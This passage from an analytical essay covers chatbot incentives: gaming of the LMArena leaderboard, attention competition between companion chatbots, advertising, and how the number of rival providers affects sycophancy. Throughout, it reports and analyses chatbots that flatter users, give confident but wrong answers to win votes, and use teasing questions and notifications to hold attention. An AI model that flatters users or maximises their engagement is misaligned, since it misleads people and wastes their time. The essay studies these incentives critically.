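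Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that picks the highest of its scores benefits from that noise.

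The dispute is about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It estimates the effect at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6 percent of votes against an equal model, and argues that new votes after release remove even that. LMArena has the stronger argument about the effect of luck alone.

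New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions differ in quality as voters judge it. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097. A provider that can test many versions will find the one that voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, and says any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. It is a benefit if the voters' favourite is also the most useful version, but visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer can easily vote for a confident but wrong one.

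Another experiment shows that a model can gain approval without gaining knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only how much of the training data came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on 500 questions drawn from the site. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena replies that an AI judge scored those 500 questions, so the result can't show how human visitors would have voted. Part of the gain could also reflect better answers, since a clearer answer is more useful even if it contains no new facts. The experiment didn't measure whether the copies had learned to flatter users.

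The site also shares its data unevenly. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. If training on these data helps a model win votes, the ranking is also part of the data feedback loop.

### Competing for time

Approval also brings people back, and a provider that earns money from attention wants them to stay. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2023) model competition for attention between platforms that each choose how addictive to make their service. A more addictive service is worse for users overall, but once they have joined, each extra minute on it is more tempting. Culverhouse College of Business' *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?* mentions intrusive notifications as one way to make a service more addictive.

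Suppose someone has 60 minutes a day for two free companion chatbots whose providers earn money from the time people spend on them. The first minute with a plain chatbot is worth 0.6 points to the user, and each further minute is worth 0.01 points less than the one before. A provider can make its chatbot sticky by adding notifications and ending every answer with a teasing question. Each minute is then worth 0.2 points more, but the interruptions take away 8 points a day, however little the user chats. The user splits the hour so that the last minute spent on each chatbot is worth the same.

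| | Time on each chatbot | Total value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 30 and 30 minutes | 27 |
| One sticky, one plain | 40 and 20 minutes | 26 |
| Both sticky | 30 and 30 minutes | 23 |

Whatever its rival does, a provider gets 10 more minutes by making its chatbot sticky. So both do it and end up with the same 30 minutes each as before, while the user loses 4 points. The user doesn't drop either chatbot, because a single sticky one would be worth only 22 points. If one company owned both, it would get the whole hour anyway, so it would have no reason to make either sticky.

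The harm depends on attention being scarce. If the user had plenty of free time, they could spend more time on one chatbot without spending less on the other, and a single owner of both chatbots would be as tempted as two rivals to make them sticky. When attention is scarce, limiting use can help. With a limit of 30 minutes a day on each chatbot, neither provider could gain time by making its chatbot sticky.

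Suppose the two companies instead earn money only from subscriptions, not from the time users spend. Each can charge at most the value its chatbot adds for someone who already uses the other. One plain chatbot is worth 18 points and two are worth 27, so each company can charge 9. If one company made its chatbot sticky, the two together would be worth 26 and that company could charge only 8, so both keep their chatbots plain.

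But better service doesn't always leave users better off. The user in this example pays 18 of the 27 points in subscriptions and keeps 9, much less than the 23 from two free, sticky chatbots. Ichihashi and Kim (2021) similarly argue in an earlier draft that users may be better off with free services, even though paid ones are less addictive.

Advertising can lower quality even when a platform has no competitors. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) proves that, in its model, a platform gains less from improving its content when its advertisements are more profitable. In one of the paper's examples, the most profitable level of quality falls to zero once advertising revenue reaches a certain level.

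Most chatbot companies offer a free version and a monthly subscription at a fixed price. A subscriber who chats for longer uses more computing power without bringing in more money, so the provider has a reason to encourage renewals but not longer chats. Advertising gives it a reason to want longer chats too. In early 2026, OpenAI began to test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT in the United States, while Anthropic said that Claude would not carry any. OpenAI says that it doesn't aim to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, but its account of the GPT-4o update lists usage patterns, alongside user ratings, among the things it looks at when it tests a new model on users.

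The model fits companion chatbots and idle conversation better than work. Someone who wants a program fixed or a letter translated would rather finish quickly, so a chatbot that wasted their time would lose them to a faster competitor.

### How rivals change the incentive to flatter

Trying another chatbot is easy, since many are free and a doubtful user can put the same question to two of them. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, and several rivals had hundreds of millions of users each. Those totals don't show how many people use more than one chatbot, or how many have ever switched to get franker advice. ChatGPT's audience grew by 80 percent in the ten months after the GPT-4o update, so the episode did it no obvious lasting damage, but a fault that lasted less than a week is a weak test of whether people would leave.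 Habit, which keeps people using the same search engine, may also keep them with one chatbot, and so may the chatbot's memory of them.

Training on feedback would encourage some sycophancy even without rivals. The added effect of competition depends on how many providers there are. Suppose all users chose in the same proportions as the 500 people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and those who picked the neutral or the challenging chatbot would all accept one candid alternative. About 55 percent of users would then prefer a flattering chatbot and 45 percent a candid one.

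With two providers, both would flatter users, because each would have half the market and would fall to 45 percent by becoming candid. With three, each would have only a third if all three flattered, so one could raise its share to 45 percent by becoming candid. The third competitor thus gives a large minority what it wants, as a third film app did for people who wanted thrillers. A single provider could do the same by letting users choose their chatbot's personality, which OpenAI promised after withdrawing the update.

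Neither remedy reaches people who are content with the flattering version because they believe it is objective. A provider that was frank with them anyway would risk losing their approval. A monopolist could take that risk more easily than a firm whose rivals were still telling users they were right, but it would also have less to fear from ignoring users altogether. None of the experiments on sycophancy varied the number of providers, so the size of this competitive pressure is unknown.
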